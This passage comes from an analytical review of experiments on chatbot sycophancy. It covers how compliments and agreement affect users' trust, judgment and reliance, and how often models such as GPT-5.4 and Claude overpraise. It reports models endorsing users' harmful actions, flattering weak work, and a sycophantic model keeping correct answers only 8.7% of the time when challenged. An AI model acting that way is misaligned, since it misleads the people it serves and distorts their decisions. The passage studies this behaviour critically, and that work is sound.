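But compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social being (4.10 against 3.56), and people who felt this trusted it more. By making it seem more social, compliments raised trust in its reliability and expertise by an estimated 0.16 points and emotional trust by 0.27. *When Flattery Backfires* found a similar conflict between warmth and inauthenticity in an experiment with a shopping assistant. Either effect could be stronger in a particular chatbot, so Sun and Wang's results don't show that compliments generally reduce trust.

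The indirect estimates also assume that authenticity influences trust. It could be the other way round, since people who already trust a chatbot may be more willing to call it sincere.

Participants' views on driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Sun and Wang found that 72.9% of those who talked to the adaptive, neutral chatbot kept or strengthened their initial opinion, compared with 67.9% for the adaptive, complimentary one. That is a difference of two or three people in groups of roughly 50. The figures for the balanced chatbots were lower, at 60.4% with compliments and 57.1% without. This analysis was exploratory and is too imprecise to show that adaptiveness or compliments entrench opinions.

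### Separating tone from agreement in other studies

A chatbot's tone may affect people differently than its agreement with them does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of how chatbots that endorse users' conduct affect users' judgment, a friendlier style modestly affected what participants thought of the model but did not change their judgments of the social situation. If this holds more generally, we should expect compliments to affect people's liking for a chatbot more than their beliefs.

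*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) varied the chatbot's stance instead. Participants' average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced their views, and 4.56 for one that opposed them. They trusted the first two significantly more than the third. Without the balanced chatbot, the results might have suggested that people trust agreement, but the balanced chatbot did at least as well as the agreeing one. The old experiments that compared praise only with criticism could mislead in the same way.

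Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an early experiment on a chatbot, found a clearer loss of trust. It used a version of ChatGPT from that period, so the results may not apply to current models. One hundred participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT, and half were given a version instructed to go along with the user's beliefs. Participants had to use the chatbot for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two.

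Carro measured reliance by checking whether participants consulted the chatbot and followed its answer. Of the 50 participants who used ordinary ChatGPT, 47 did so on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 who used the agreeable version, a difference of 36 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 21 to 51). Stated trust, measured with a questionnaire before and after the task, fell slightly with the agreeable version and rose with the ordinary one.

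Carro also showed half of each group the right answer after each question, to test whether people distrusted the chatbot only because they had caught it making mistakes. Sixteen people who used the agreeable version and did not see the right answers followed it every time. But 15 of them said its answers weren't reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

These 16 people show that reliance is hard to measure when a chatbot is agreeable. If you guess that Napoleon died in June and the chatbot confirms it, you can "follow" its answer just by keeping your own. Some participants who counted as relying on the agreeable version may have ignored it, in which case the true gap in reliance is larger than 36 points. But people may also have stopped using it because it told them nothing new, which isn't quite the same as distrust. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was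 highly exaggerated and that the experiment can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its substance, so the experiment is weak evidence about compliments in particular.

### Feedback on writing

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether sycophantic feedback leads to worse writing. They had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person then got feedback from a chatbot at least twice and revised the draft. All four chatbots used GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions about style, and the others had instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic.

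A separate language model scored the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which chatbot the writer had used. Writing improved by 0.34 points with objective feedback, 0.29 with the default model, 0.32 with mild sycophancy and 0.24 with strong sycophancy. The final scores did not differ significantly after adjustment for the quality of the first draft.

Sycophantic feedback did no detectable harm here, though the average improvement was only 0.3 points. The confidence intervals include differences from the default model of up to about 0.15 points in either direction, half the average improvement. People who used the objective chatbot revised more, adding an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one. The extra revision might have mattered more on a harder task than writing a complaint about headphones.

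In a second experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the same four chatbots. They rated the objective chatbot as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of five) and less satisfying than each of the other three. But they didn't rate either sycophantic chatbot significantly higher than the default model.

Flattery may still appeal to people, because the default model was already quite flattering. When users said they really liked the work they were asking about, its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons with a clear difference. The figure was 65.2% for the objective chatbot and just over 90% for the sycophantic ones. A more cautious conclusion is that extra sycophancy added little. Naveed and Fain also varied tone and agreement together, so they can't tell whether people disliked the objective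 chatbot's manner or its disagreement.

Flattering feedback may have harmful effects that appear too late for a short experiment to detect. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' own accounts of sycophancy in ChatGPT. Some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence in it rested on flattery. Others welcomed the validation, and a few said it had helped their mental health. Such accounts can't show how common either reaction is.

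What a chatbot tutor praises may also matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite psychological research that links praise for the person ("You are brilliant") to self-worth that depends on success, and praise for the process ("You worked hard on this") to greater persistence. This research is about praise from people, but a chatbot tutor that keeps calling a student brilliant could plausibly also make the student's self-worth depend on success.

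### Do people look for a motive?

Sun and Wang's participants could call the chatbot insincere without thinking that it wanted anything from them. Chai and colleagues found that customers took flattery better from robots than from humans because they saw no motive behind it, which suggests that the difference between insincerity and having a motive matters. But customers preferred sincere praise from humans, because it seemed altruistic. Machines may therefore get less blame for flattery but also less credit for sincere praise.

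Making the robot look more human did not change this. But when the researchers drew attention to the robot's thought processes, people saw more of a motive in what it said, and their preference for praise over flattery grew. The same might happen with chatbots that display their reasoning before they answer, since users who see it may wonder why the chatbot complimented them. However, a shop robot is quite different from a chatbot that helps with essays, so the result may not transfer.

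Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Chai and colleagues' work, together with Fogg and Nass's 1997 experiment, as evidence that praise from AI influences people even when they recognise it as insincere. But Chai and colleagues' main result is that people see no motive behind the compliment, which is different from recognising that it is insincere. Fogg and Nass's experiment was small but tested the claim more directly.

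### Companions, and those who overhear them

In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write conversations in which a chatbot validated the user, claimed to have emotions, used terms of endearment, or otherwise acted like a companion. Participants rated these chatbots as less likeable than chatbots not instructed to behave this way, both in a sample of 628 Americans and in one of 3,646 people from four countries. The effects were tiny, with coefficients of −0.08 and −0.04 for ratings on five-point scales.

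Terms of endearment such as "my darling" caused much of the negative effect. Validation had a smaller effect, though in the American sample it lowered trust in the chatbot as a source of information. An automated check also found validation in 57% of the conversations that were not supposed to contain it, which weakens the comparison between conversations with and without validation.

More importantly, the participants were reading someone else's conversation. When one person flatters another, onlookers are much more suspicious than the person being flattered, and the same could be true of flattery from a chatbot. Participants may find it cloying when a chatbot tells a stranger that his feelings are completely understandable, even if the stranger is glad to hear it.

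*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which lasted three weeks. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. This suggests that people enjoy receiving flattery that observers dislike. However, the sycophantic chatbots affirmed users' views and beliefs more broadly, so compliments alone may not have the same appeal. Researchers could compare recipients and observers directly by having one person chat with a complimentary chatbot and another read the transcript, then asking both how much they liked the chatbot.

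### How chatbot compliments differ from those of the 1990s

The compliments in the Animal Game would have fitted almost any question a participant typed. A language model can refer to the user's own words, which makes its praise harder to dismiss as a stock phrase, even when it is just as undeserved. In one of Vennemeyer and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" by calling the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting".

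A modern chatbot can also plausibly judge an essay, which the guessing-game program could not do. Users therefore have some reason to believe its praise. How much they should believe depends on how often it praises bad work. Suppose half of all essays are good, and a chatbot calls 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones excellent. The probability that an essay is good, given that the chatbot has praised it, is:

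0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The praise has raised the probability that the essay is good only from 50% to 60%. If the writer wrongly thinks the chatbot praises just 10% of bad essays, she will put that probability at 90%. In the Animal Game, praise was equally likely for good and bad questions, so it carried no information. Chatbot praise usually carries a little, which makes it easier to overestimate.

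People can also talk with chatbots for much longer than they did in most of these experiments. Naveed and Fain's policy discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges each, and the Animal Game had twelve rounds. With long use, people might tire of compliments, realize that the chatbot praises everything, or become attached to it. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study makes it less likely that affirmation quickly loses its appeal, but a similar study would need to vary only the compliments to show whether praise loses its appeal quickly.

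Sun and Wang also did not reveal the chatbot's instructions until the end of their experiment, so participants could believe its compliments. Researchers could test whether people enjoy a chatbot's praise when they know it is empty by repeating the 1997 experiment with a chatbot that gives tailored compliments to one group and acknowledges the comparison group's work without evaluating it.

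## Do users prefer sycophantic answers, and what happens to their judgment?

People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that stays neutral or criticises them. But they don't seem to want one that is more sycophantic than ordinary chatbots already are. The effect on their judgment is less certain, because the largest effects come from experiments comparing a chatbot that excused people with one that told them they were wrong.

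Myra Cheng and colleagues published those experiments in *Science* in March 2026, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They studied social sycophancy, which is broader than praise. For example, if a user tells a chatbot "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you," the reply contradicts her but will probably please her.

### How often do chatbots and people take the user's side?

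Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the tests took place between March and August 2025. There were three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional advice columnist.
- 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all of these posts, it was the author.
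- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having posted some documents.

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the replies and then calculated:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

On average, the models endorsed what the user did in 87% of the advice requests, compared with 39% for people. They sided with the poster in 51% of the forum posts. One poster couldn't find a bin in a park and had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. A human reader answered that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The models endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time on average, with a range from 22% to 71%, but there were no human replies for comparison.

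Models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did (87% versus 39%). The paper's headline figure of 49% is the gap in percentage points, not the relative increase.

The formula also leaves out most of the replies. Many answered the question without taking a clear position on what the user had done, and two research assistants could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. Across all the replies in the preprint's tables, models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of cases and people in 12%. The difference in explicit disapproval is more striking, at about 3% for models and 19% for people.

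The human replies may have been unusually blunt. Most were top-voted comments on Reddit, where readers can reward harsh answers to strangers. A friend would probably have been gentler. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's norms may be unrepresentative, but report similar results when they used the judgments of paid online participants instead.

The forum result is harder to interpret than the advice requests, which are better evidence of a bias towards the user. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would also have sided with the author about half the time. People's rate was 0% only because the researchers had picked posts where readers blamed the author. We would also need to know how often the models blamed authors whom readers had excused to tell whether the models were lenient or just inaccurate.

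### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Reddit readers had blamed all four posters, but GPT-4o had excused them. Half of the participants read GPT-4o's reply, and the other half read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to say that the poster was in the wrong, using the arguments from the human reply to the post.

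The third experiment was more realistic. Participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a small party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot had instructions to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to view them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had instructions to be polite and empathic.

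Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. They also rated the quality of the reply, how likely they were to use its source again, and two kinds of trust in that source. Performance trust is confidence that the source is capable and dependable, and moral trust is confidence in its integrity and goodwill.

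The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a disapproving one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. Percentages are relative to the average rating after a disapproving reply.

| Outcome | Vignettes, tone varied (804 people) | Vignettes, source label varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
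| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (−28%) | −1.03 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 (9%) | +0.90 | +0.46 (9%) |
| Performance trust | +0.27 (6%) | +0.68 | +0.43 (8%) |
| Moral trust | +0.29 (6%) | +0.68 | +0.45 (9%) |
| Intention to return | +0.54 (13%) | +0.96 | +0.61 (13%) |

The figures without percentages are regression estimates, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. But all the differences are in the same direction. People who were told they were in the right felt more in the right, were less willing to make amends, and thought more highly of the chatbot.

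The live chat is the most informative of the three. The effects there on people's view of the conflict were smaller than in the vignettes, presumably because people already had opinions about their own conflicts. Someone imagining herself in a stranger's position has little to go on except the reply she just read, so she may partly be repeating the reply's judgment when she gives her rating.

Judging by the percentages, the average rating for feeling in the right in the live chat was about 5.2 after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Average willingness to repair was about 4.4 and 4.9, so those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were still slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends. The two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in feeling in the right, and by roughly 0.3 in willingness to repair, quality, trust and intention to return, with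 standard deviations estimated from the confidence intervals.

The outcome closest to actual behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. The difference is large, but in the vignettes the recipient was fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. Many may simply have elaborated on the verdict they had read.

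### Why didn't a warm tone change people's judgments?

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Some participants read an impersonal reply, and others read the same content in the style of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". The warm tone had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change how much a sycophantic reply affected either one.

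The sycophantic reply probably had almost the same effect in the warm and impersonal tones. It raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.07 points in the impersonal tone and by an average of 2.04 points across both tones, so the effect in the warm tone must have been about 2.01 points. With around 200 people in each group, the difference between the tones is uncertain by roughly half a point either way, which is small compared with an effect of two points.

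This is probably because a friendly greeting contains no information about who was at fault. "Your family kept asking, so you had little choice" does give a reason to think the man was in the right, and that reason is the same in either tone.

Tone did seem to affect what people thought of the source. With an impersonal tone, the sycophantic reply raised moral trust by 0.61 points. With a warm tone, this advantage almost disappeared (interaction −0.57). In the preprint, warmth raised moral trust in the disapproving reply by about 0.4 points and slightly lowered it in the sycophantic one. This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that compliments made a chatbot seem less authentic if it also adopted the user's opinion.

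This suggests that a chatbot can tell people they were wrong without losing their trust, if it does so kindly. Some of the apparent preference for sycophancy may therefore be a preference for warmth over cold criticism. But the evidence is thin, because the confidence interval for the interaction only just excludes zero, and because people in the live chat still had less moral trust in the disapproving chatbot, even though it too was instructed to be empathic.

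The experiment also didn't vary praise. A reply can be warm without complimenting the user, and a compliment such as "That was a generous thing to do" is also a judgment of the user's conduct. Compliments of that kind might well influence moral judgments even if friendliness alone doesn't.

### Why did an AI label lower trust but not influence?

The second experiment kept the impersonal tone and varied the supposed source. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system. Both groups received the same AI-generated replies.

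People preferred replies labeled as human. The label raised moral trust by 1.09 points, performance trust by 0.56, rated quality by 0.64 and intention to return by 0.67. It had a larger effect on moral trust than sycophancy did.

But the label made no significant difference to whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, and the sycophantic reply had about the same effect on these judgments whichever label it had. The published averages are again almost identical to the estimates for a single label, so the experiment probably wasn't just too small to detect a difference.

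People were influenced just as much by an adviser they trusted less, possibly because they could assess the adviser's arguments for themselves. Trust matters most when we can't check what we're told. If a stranger tells you that the last train leaves at 11:40, whether you believe him depends on whether you think he knows. But if he points out that your brother was the one who told his wife about the pregnancy, you can assess that argument yourself. The replies in the vignettes consisted mostly of arguments like this.

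This result is nearly the opposite of Lee's finding that flattery could make people like a computer more but follow it less. In both cases, people's ratings of the source did not predict well how much it influenced them.

Participants who saw the AI label learned only that a chatbot wrote the reply, not that it would have excused almost anyone. In the older experiments, researchers told participants that the praise was empty. To repeat that test, researchers would have to tell participants that the chatbot had instructions to take their side. If participants still felt more in the right, that would be much stronger evidence that knowing about sycophancy doesn't protect people from it.

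### The missing neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users prefer and trust sycophantic AI, and warn that this gives developers a reason to keep it sycophantic. But they compared sycophancy only with disapproval. In the live chat, people's average intention to return was about 5.3 after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.7 after the disapproving one. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, we can't tell whether this difference arose mainly because people enjoy being told they are right or because they dislike being told they are wrong. Older studies that compared praise only with criticism had the same problem.

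The researchers say they left out a neutral condition because, when they tried neutral replies, people often interpreted them as implicitly affirming. This is plausible. If you describe how you cut your sister out of a party and ask what to do next, a chatbot that just offers suggestions has accepted your account. But this isn't a very good reason to omit the condition, because what matters for users is how they respond to a chatbot that doesn't openly take sides, even if some of them hear mild approval in it. If they like it as much as the sycophantic one, developers could make chatbots less sycophantic without making them much less appealing.

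The disapproving chatbot in the live chat was told to treat every user as wrong, even though the researchers had deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts where either side might have a reasonable case. In the vignettes, Reddit readers had at least agreed that the author was at fault. Some live-chat participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and they were right to rate the chatbot's quality low. For the same reason, we can't assume that people who felt less in the right after talking to it had better judgment. Some may have been talked into apologising for no good reason.

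Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make a related criticism in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, that such a comparison can't identify the effect of talking to an AI rather than not using one. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a group that received no reply or report ratings from before the conversation, so the gap of about one point could mean that sycophancy made people more self-righteous, that disapproval made them humbler, or some of each.

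### Sycophancy compared with neutrality

Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and her co-author Cinoo Lee, have since compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For the neutral version, they had a language model write a reply, then removed any validating or affirming language in a second step.

In one study, 391 participants discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic version, and people preferred the sycophantic one. It scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support, which means recognising the user's strengths, and 0.54 higher on emotional support. The two versions did not differ significantly in how informative people found them.

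In another study, 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, and the reported test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by roughly 20% and 25%. It was more than twice as popular as the neutral one, so the preference isn't only a dislike of criticism. But 45% of people chose one of the others, and each conversation lasted just three turns, which may be too short to find out whether the advice is any good.

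The evidence for effects on judgment is weaker. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. In their three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. We would expect this if challenging people reduces their certainty and agreeing with them adds little to it.

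These results make it more likely that a good part of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the disapproving replies. They aren't a failed replication, because those experiments measured whether people felt in the right and wanted to apologise, not blame or perspective-taking. A person can think her friend did nothing wrong and still feel in the right herself.

Sycophancy is also a matter of degree, as Cheng and colleagues note. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read about conflicts at work or in private life and see a reply at one of five levels of validation, including a neutral one. With several levels, researchers can check whether people's ratings keep rising with validation or level off.

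### Do people want more sycophancy than they already get?

The more practical comparison for developers is between an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one, because most people don't use a neutral chatbot with all the affirmation removed.

Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists at Carnegie Mellon University, made this comparison with about 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much to invest in a fund. Each participant did ten tasks. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either talked to one of two chatbots for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and concise, and one also had an instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

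The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it mentioned supported the user's inclination. The extra instruction raised this to 77% and also made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering.

People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They also chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later task, knowing that the choice would count for some participants. About 65% chose the same one, but the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. The confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points, so the extra sycophancy almost certainly didn't make people noticeably more likely to choose the same chatbot. By comparison, using a newer model instead of an older one raised the figure by 5.6 points.

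This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that making the default chatbot more sycophantic didn't improve its ratings. Their participants also trusted the objective chatbot less than the default one. In a separate test where a user repeatedly challenged the chatbots' answers, the objective one was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. The participants rated conversations about policy opinions, where they were unlikely to notice this unreliability. They might have rated the chatbots differently if they had seen one abandon a correct answer.

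Together, the experiments suggest that people like some affirmation, that ordinary chatbots already provide about as much as they want, and that adding more has no benefit. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar interpretation but say their results don't show that people dislike sycophancy itself.

However, the studies also differ in subject. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about their own troubles, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, such as estimating a stranger's tax bill, had little to do with anyone's self-image, so few people would need reassurance about them. Someone who has just fallen out with her sister might welcome much more affirmation than an ordinary chatbot gives, but neither study tested this.

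### Better decisions from a sycophantic chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot can improve people's decisions. They measured polarisation, defined as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy entrenches people's first thoughts, talking to the chatbot should widen this gap.

The gap between the two groups' choices narrowed instead. It was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and 0.22 smaller after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot. People also made slightly more accurate decisions in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom the economists had surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

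This is probably because even a chatbot that favours the user's side mentions some things the user hadn't thought of. If 62% of the considerations support the user's inclination, the user is more likely to have overlooked the 38% that don't.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap in participants' choices was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that wasn't significant. The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the ordinary chatbot's benefit, though it didn't leave choices measurably more polarised than if people had decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, while apparently improving their accuracy by less.

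Of the aspects of sycophancy the researchers examined, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on decisions, and flattering language predicted it least. The researchers compared results across conversations and tasks and didn't test flattery alone, so flattery might have had some effect of its own. But the finding agrees with the result for warm tone in the *Science* experiments. What a chatbot says about the question seems to affect people's decisions more than how nicely it speaks to them.

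Sycophancy may do more damage in other areas. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised political issues, but that explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models sometimes did. Naveed and Fain cite work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Users in that situation start out wrong, so a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them withholds the correction they need.

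### Repeated use

Most of these experiments involved a single sitting. The exception is Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions or used no chatbot. The topics usually involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for such decisions could do real harm.

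Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and said they were more likely to act on the advice. That advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user, so sycophancy could affect how people handle a conflict even if it barely changes whom they blame for it.

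The sycophantic chatbot also had small effects on how people regarded the rest of their social lives. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were a little less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), though they spent no less time with other people. Their intellectual humility and their tendency to rate themselves above the average person didn't change, which is some evidence against the idea that a few weeks of validation make people conceited.

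The researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to take part, with a $10 bonus for completing all 12, so participants did not have to decide for themselves whether to come back. Dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic chatbot and the other two, but the payments could easily have hidden a difference.

Evidence that people return to sycophantic chatbots is still indirect. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, and Conlon and Schwardmann gave them a choice within an hour-long experiment. Someone might say she would return to a flattering chatbot and then forget about it, or complain about the flattery but use it every day because it's good at fixing spreadsheets. A more direct test would be to randomly assign people to an ordinary or a less sycophantic version of a chatbot they already use, without paying them to talk to it, and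 count how often they open it over the next few months.

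## How much do current language models flatter, and do users' ratings teach them to?

Chatbots praise users in most of their replies. In one large set of test conversations, between an eighth and a third of replies contained excessive praise, depending on the model. Users' ratings probably contribute to this, because developers train chatbots partly on what people like. But most of the evidence about ratings is about chatbots agreeing with users rather than praising them, and there are other likely causes.

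### Calculating how much praise is too much

Vennemeyer and colleagues measure sycophantic praise by comparing the praise in a reply with the praise the user deserved. A language model rates the intensity of each compliment in the reply, sentence by sentence, from 0 to 1. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise, P.

The warranted praise, W, depends on how good the user's contribution is (V) and how well we would expect this user to do (E), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

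W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter α sets the most praise anyone can deserve, β₀ determines how much people deserve for doing exactly as well as expected, and β₁ determines how quickly this rises if they do better. Then:

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

A reply with too little praise scores zero, so stinginess in one reply can't cancel out flattery in another.

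Suppose α = 1, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 3 (invented numbers). An engineer and a young child each answer an arithmetic question, and a chatbot gives both praise worth 0.7. We expect the engineer to do well (E = 0.9) and the child to do badly (E = 0.1). A right answer has V = 1 and a wrong one V = 0.

| User | Answer | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Right | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Child | Right | 0.85 | 0 |
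| Engineer | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Child | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The same compliment for the same right answer is excessive for the engineer but not for the child.

The full measure does this calculation separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, then takes a weighted sum. To choose the parameters, two of the researchers judged whether the praise was excessive in 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the team fitted the formula to some of these judgments. The fitted values (α ≈ 3.2, β₀ ≈ −1.3, β₁ ≈ 4.2) allow more praise than the invented ones. With them, the engineer would deserve about 0.92 points of outcome praise for a right answer, so a compliment worth 0.7 wouldn't be excessive. The measure therefore mostly flags gushing replies and praise for poor work, not mild praise for a right answer.

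### Do people agree with the measure?

The researchers tested the measure on replies they had not used to fit it. It scored a randomly chosen excessive reply higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.4 achieved 70% when the researchers asked it to judge the conversations directly. Adding up the praise, without considering whether the user deserved it, achieved 85%. Calculating how much praise is warranted therefore helps, but the amount of praise alone accounts for most of the improvement over chance.

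These tests compare the measure with the judgments of the people who designed it. For a tougher test, the researchers recruited two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of experience, gave them only a definition of praise, and had them judge the replies. On their judgments, the measure's success rate fell to 84%, still well above GPT-5.4's 70%.

People agree only moderately about what is excessive. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 between the two researchers, 0.58 between the two teachers, and 0.45 on average between a teacher and the researchers. The researchers probably share some standards that outsiders don't, so someone else could reasonably refit the formula and get different rates.

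### How often do four models overpraise?

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested each of four models in 13,200 conversations. Each conversation paired an invented user, such as a five-year-old or a chemistry professor, with a contribution of known quality.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |
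| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |

We can't tell from these figures whether Claude or GPT-5.4 flatters more. When researchers judged replies by hand, they found excessive praise in 18.6% of Claude's and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's. This reverses the order of the two models, but the difference is within the margin of error. The figures for GPT-5.4 also seem to contain a mistake. Its rate was 7.1% when users just gave their contribution and 15.2% when they added "What do you think?" Each condition made up half of the conversations, so the overall rate should be about 11.2%, not 15.1%. The figures for the other three models average out correctly. Qwen and DeepSeek overpraised at least 1.9 times as often as either Claude or GPT-5.4, and these problems can't explain a gap that large.

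The subject of the conversation mattered even more than the model. Claude overpraised users in 41.9% of conversations about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. The human judges also found a large gap between subjects, with excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies about morality and 1.0% of those about chemistry, so the gap isn't just a product of the formula.

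One likely reason is that chemistry questions have right answers. If a user picks a wrong answer, there is little to praise, and if she picks the right one, some praise is fair. But a chatbot can call almost any moral argument nuanced. In one test, a user justified becoming a doctor on the grounds that "being there seems better than walking away", and Claude called the answer "thoughtful and well-reasoned". Praise for insight, as in this example, was the most common kind and was nearly always excessive, while praise for getting something done was excessive much less often.

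The models' praise also varied too little with what users deserved. GPT-5.4's observed praise averaged 0.43 for the contributions that deserved least and 1.87 for those that deserved most. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that warranted praise rose nearly 200-fold over the same range, but that ratio is so large because the formula puts the warranted praise for bad work close to zero. It is more telling that bad work still got a fair amount of praise.

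The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of subjects. Moral reasoning made up about 18% of the conversations but nearly two-thirds of Claude's excessive praise. A student who uses Claude for chemistry homework would get hardly any, while someone who asks it about moral dilemmas would get a lot. So the 12% isn't an estimate of how often real users are overpraised. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

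### How can users' liking get into a model?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually to imitate good replies. After that, many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

1. People see two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these choices. It gives any reply a score.
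3. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

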